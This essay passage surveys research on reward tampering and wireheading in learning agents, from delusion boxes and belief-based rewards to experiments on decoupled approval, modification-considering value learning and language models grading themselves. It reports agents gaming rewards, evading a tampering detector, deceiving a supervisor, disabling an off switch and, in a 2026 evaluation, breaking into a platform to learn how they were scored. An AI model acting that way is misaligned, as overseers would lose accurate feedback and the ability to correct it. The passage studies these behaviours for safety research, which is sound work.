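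This would help with a difficulty that Armstrong and colleagues raise. They think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The combined design lets people repair mistakes later, but the agent has no more reason to keep the repair channel open than the ignoring agent had to fix the user's broken connection.

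### Fooling an intact reward function

A correct reward function can still give the wrong reward if its inputs are false, as when the self-driving car exploits the bug in its GPS receiver. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function receives the same false inputs.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this problem with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets the agent change its observations of the world however it chooses. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least *p*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If it expects an average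 reward of 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can produce those observations directly, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge won't use the box consistently, because the box hides the more complicated world the agent could be learning about. They add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, though designed to rewrite itself cautiously, would not stop an agent from using the box.

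In a grid example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four squares through a camera it can modify, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent adds a fake diamond to its view. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the causal diagram, the path runs from the action to the way observations depend on the world, then to the observation and the reward. A standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs (Claim 6).

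Some changes in what a camera records are harmless, such as those caused by the agent turning its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the observations and the task-relevant features outside its intended range. By this definition, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent tampers when it puts a sheet of paper in front of its camera, even though the camera records the paper accurately.

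An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with the camera, because it needs the camera to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason.

### Rewarding the whole history

One solution is to base the reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations. In the camera grid, the reward function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops, which puts the diamond in the goal area. The agent would get no reward for fake diamonds because it would have to leave this route to get them. More generally, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the input tampering problem (Claim 7). This function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy.

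The proof is correct but has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly, without reinforcement learning. A useful function would have to identify success achieved in ways the designer hadn't thought of, and detect from the history when the agent had corrupted its observations. A history-based function also can't, by itself, deter an agent from replacing it, because it can't penalise anything once it has been replaced.

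### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard's alternative is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world. In one of the paper's examples, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent can observe the switch and earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next setting. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. It could use a delusion box to set its observations to whatever it chooses, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the real switch and average only 0.5.

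Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples, including this one, but did not prove a general result. The agents in them avoid delusion because they cannot fully predict the world and so keep benefiting from observing it. In a deterministic world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard answers worries about inaccurate models by saying that they cause much simpler disasters than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while trying to dry their hair.

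Everitt and colleagues implement the idea with a reward function that takes as input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of what it has seen and done. Observations no longer determine the reward directly, but they keep the agent's beliefs tied to the world.

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs brings back time inconsistency, because the predictive model that produces those beliefs can change. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old encoding will encourage the opposite behavior, though nothing in the world has changed. Either further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

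The designer can again choose between a considering agent and an ignoring agent. If the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, a considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model (Claim 8), but an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9).

The solution to input tampering in Claim 9 works only if the reward function correctly interprets the agent's beliefs. If it rewards a belief state that doesn't correspond to success, the agent can earn reward by getting into that state. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no reason to alter its predictive model keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs, so the beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle". Interpreting them in practice may be very hard. Everitt and Hutter had already warned in 2016 that designers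 may struggle to write a utility function over the internal states of a neural network, because they don't know what those states represent.

The agent's beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they might be observed again. In the camera grid they might, because trying to add a fifth fake object removes all the fakes and clears the agent's view.

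### The combined agent

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the ignoring form of current-reward-function optimisation. At step *k*, the agent scores a future step *t* as

R(B<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>),

where B<sub>t</sub> is the belief state it predicts for step *t* using its current predictive model, and Θ<sub>k</sub> is its current reward function. It adds up these scores for every policy, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the calculation at the next step with whatever model and function it has by then.

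In a grid with both kinds of tampering, this agent would gain nothing by changing its reward parameters, because it uses the current ones to score its plan. Fake diamonds wouldn't help either if its predicted beliefs still tracked the real diamonds and the reward function could identify them from those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for such an agent.

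In the appendix's equations, the agent's actions can change its later observations and predictive models, but each later reward function depends only on the previous one and the intended task. The equations therefore leave out reward function tampering, and the argument that the agent has no reason to tamper in this way still depends on Claim 3 and its assumptions about the reward function.

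## Whether the designs carry over to trained systems

The final version of the reward tampering paper describes its agents in equations and pseudocode and reports no trained agents. Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. Most tests so far concern one of their ideas, that an agent should judge plans by its current reward function.

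### Building an agent that judges by its current reward

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter had already tried this on a small scale in 2019, in the grid where the agent can push the words that set the rules. The grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so an agent earns the most reward by first pushing the reward word until rocks count. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. The alternative agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for diamonds, and followed whichever one the current rules selected. Everitt and colleagues report that it did not tamper, and that it collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds.

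The designers did the hard part for this agent by deciding in advance that only rocks and diamonds could matter and by giving it a separate estimate for each.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained neural network agents in a three-dimensional world. The agent gathers apples, and the distance between two blocks encodes its feedback, so it can change the feedback by pushing a block. Their solution, decoupled approval, uses a supervisor who rates actions. The agent picks two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the rating, that rating is credited to the other action, which is no more likely than usual to be a tampering action. As long as tampering raises every rating by the same amount, its effect on learning averages out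 to zero.

The standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and had an average return of 1.0. The better of two decoupled agents tampered in 6 per cent and had an average return of 13.7. An agent whose rewards did not pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, so the decoupled agent's tampering was probably accidental. Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising a standard agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. The comparison suggests that changing what the agent gains from tampering works better than trying to detect it, but it rests on two runs per agent and a simulated supervisor with accurate opinions. The proof also fails if an action can specifically raise its own ratings.

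In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested current-reward-function optimisation more directly in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They built it into standard algorithms that store their experiences and train on samples of them. Their method decides whether the agent should learn from a new experience.

The agent has a reward model R, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which estimates the total reward to follow. When an observed reward differs noticeably from R's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and gives them equal further training. One copy trains on the new experience and the other doesn't. The method then simulates each copy's policy for *n* steps and scores it as

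Σ γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) + γ<sup>n</sup> Q(s<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n</sub>), with the sum running from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1.

Here s<sub>t</sub> and a<sub>t</sub> are the state and action at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and R and Q keep their current settings throughout. The agent stores the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy.

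Suppose the agent flips a switch that makes rocks worth +10. The copy that learns from this pursues rocks. The current reward model comes from a world where rocks were worth -1, so it gives that copy the lower score, and the method discards the experience. The agent may still flip the switch while exploring, but it doesn't learn to do so on purpose.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. The last column of the table covers a simpler alternative, which freezes the reward model after initial training and trains on its predictions from then on.

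| Task | Intended behaviour | Available exploit | Does a frozen reward model suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays +5 each time, but using it moves the box down | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No fair comparison |
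| Rocks and Diamonds | Gather diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Yes |
| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region pays +50 | Yes |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hard impacts at speed trigger a false sensor bonus | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running with a lowered front triggers a false sensor bonus | Yes |

Over ten runs per task, the ordinary algorithms learned the exploits. In all seven tasks, the new method's final performance was close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with the task, the method accepted every experience and learned the best policy, so it does not simply refuse everything unfamiliar.

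A common alternative is to keep the agent's behaviour close to a trusted policy. For Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found no strength for this constraint, in any run, that favoured the intended behaviour over both the exploit and the trusted policy itself.

The method needs starting data free of exploits. Opryshko and colleagues collected this data for the gridworlds in versions without the exploit. For the robots, random movement was enough because it rarely sets off the false bonuses. Without initial training on this data, the method did no better than the ordinary algorithm. The method's extra computation made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

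The starting data also determine what the agent will defend. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences, the same weakness Everitt and colleagues found in the time-inconsistency-considering agent. If the reward model has learned to value the wrong thing, as it might from the bonus targets in CoastRunners, the method will accept experiences that exploit that error.

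The frozen reward model matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This weakens the case for the more elaborate method but is encouraging for the underlying idea, since a frozen model is about the simplest way to judge by a stored reward function. But a frozen model can't learn from corrections, and it fails where the initial data were misleading. In Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward.

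Tomato Watering is the only one of the four gridworlds that gives the agent false observations, because a bucket there makes dry tomatoes look watered. The method worked in that task only because the researchers supplied a world model that kept track of the real tomatoes. Belief-based rewards need such a model too, and the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn one. The simulations in most of the other tasks also used the true rules of the environment. A learned model worked as well in Box Moving, the only task where Opryshko and colleagues tried one.

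### When the predictions are wrong

Yampolskiy objected that an agent that is 99 per cent accurate will still make a fatal mistake after enough changes to itself. Opryshko and colleagues propose a method in which the agent repeatedly judges such changes, and they prove a limit on the damage one mistaken judgment can do.

Let J(π) be the return that a policy π would earn under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) the agent's estimate of it. Call the policy that results from learning the new experience π⁺ and the one that results from ignoring it π⁰. Suppose neither estimate is wrong by more than ε. The method accepts the experience only if Ĵ(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁰), so for any experience it accepts,

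J(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁺) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π⁰) − ε ≥ J(π⁰) − 2ε.

Accepting an experience can therefore reduce the intended return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. By similar reasoning, the method never rejects an experience that would increase the intended return by more than 2ε.

If the simulation follows the true rules and averages over enough runs, the error in the estimate is at most

(1 − γ<sup>n</sup>)/(1 − γ) × ε<sub>R</sub> + γ<sup>n</sup> × ε<sub>Q</sub>,

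where ε<sub>R</sub> and ε<sub>Q</sub> are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. The usual gridworld settings are γ = 0.95 and *n* = 30, which give about 15.7ε<sub>R</sub> + 0.21ε<sub>Q</sub>. With a perfect value function and a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.05 per step, 2ε comes to about 1.6. The highest possible return is 20 if no reward exceeds 1. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller, because the same estimator scores both policies and many of its errors cancel.

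This answers part of Yampolskiy's objection. He calculates as if a wrong prediction were fatal, but here a small error causes only a small loss. However, the bound covers only one decision. Small losses can add up over many decisions, and ε can grow because each accepted experience also trains the estimator used to evaluate the next one. The error is also likely to be largest where accuracy matters most, since tampering leads to situations that are rare in the reward model's training data. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, the method became less reliable at rejecting harmful experiences.

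Yampolskiy's objection is weaker against an ignoring agent, which doesn't evaluate changes to its reward function. A wrong prediction could lead a considering agent to accept a harmful change, but it could make an ignoring agent tamper only by accident. Better predictions would make these accidents rarer, but would make a standard agent better at tampering.

An agent with no incentive to tamper can still exploit errors in the reward function it already has. In one Ant run with a frozen reward model, the policy found behaviour with predicted returns far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

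### What a network learns to pursue

All of these arguments assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote. Everitt and colleagues say that their paper is solely about outer alignment, a term they take from Evan Hubinger and colleagues for whether the training objective is the right one. It therefore leaves out inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues that objective.

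*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a form of search for a policy that maximises expected reward. If the search succeeds, an agent that can get more reward by tampering will learn to tamper. The paper also lists a separate danger, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that diverges from the intended one in new situations.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training will usually produce an agent that cares about reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognising, grabbing and binning trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but nothing has trained it to want the changes. It may even avoid pressing the button,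 because it predicts that doing so would make it stop putting trash away. Omohundro's chess machine leaves its counter alone for a similar reason.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it in training. If the robot gets reward exactly when it bins trash, training favors a robot that wants clean floors as much as one that wants reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that they require more exploration than any real agent could survive.

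Turner's argument implies that a network trained on ordinary reward may not try to tamper, and that a network trained on one of Everitt and colleagues' objectives may not adopt that objective. The argument applies least to the agents in the paper's pseudocode, which use a planner to score each policy with an explicit reward function. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and contain no such planner.

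Several replies accept that reward need not become the goal but expect something close to it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), treats reward-seeking as a substantive hypothesis rather than a given, but thinks it natural to favour the view that models will learn goals "in the vicinity of" reward. Such a model might value its sensor readings, people's ratings or a number in a database, and what it would tamper with depends on which of these it values. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) also grants that a trained agent may not optimise its training reward, but argues that incentives to seek power are still likely if it learns some goal in training. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, mentions the writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms.

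Two further points weaken Turner's conclusion. A network trained without a planner may develop one internally. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this later training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted the second point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

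For simple algorithms, mathematics can settle part of the question. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions may be overridden. Q-learning's rule for valuing actions doesn't refer to overrides, so if the algorithm tries every action in every state often enough, it converges on the policy that would be best if no action were ever overridden.

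In one of their tests, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in it earns one point more in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

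| Algorithm | What it learned | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Choose the real task and exploit the flaw everywhere | The supervisor stops it: −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

Virtual Sarsa learns from the action its policy would have taken next, and empirical Sarsa from the action that actually followed. Both are on-policy (they evaluate the policy they are following), so Langlois and Everitt reject the earlier suggestion that on-policy algorithms respond to interventions and off-policy ones such as Q-learning ignore them. An algorithm's response depends instead on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, which in this test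 produced an agent that deceives its supervisor. In another test, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone.

These results concern overridden actions, not altered reward functions. An algorithm that ignores interruptions can still learn to tamper if it trains on the observed reward. In Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds, the ordinary algorithm, a form of Q-learning, learned the exploits. To build Everitt and colleagues' ignoring agent, a designer also has to replace the observed reward with the current reward function's score.

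In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) ran the clearest test with language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so the difference between them isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward.

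When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy in the control condition was about 0.20. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grades set the reward, and there was little or no inflation when they didn't. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

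The grade is the reward function's only information about the answer, so inflating it is a simple form of input tampering. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's essay covers, and the models learned to tamper anyway. Training could have strengthened a habit of writing high grades without giving the models any desire for reward, so the result doesn't refute Turner. But it shows that tampering doesn't require such a desire when the tampering action is easy to find by chance. Everitt and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that "competence often precedes comprehension". The experiment used two small models and made tampering as easy as writing a number, so it is weak evidence about how often larger models would find harder ways to tamper.

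In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them. The incident shows that current agents can go to great lengths to investigate the process that scores them. It can't show whether they valued a high score for its own sake, wanted it for some other purpose or were following habits that training had rewarded. It also doesn't test Everitt and colleagues' designs, because that would require comparing agents with the same abilities and opportunities but different objectives.
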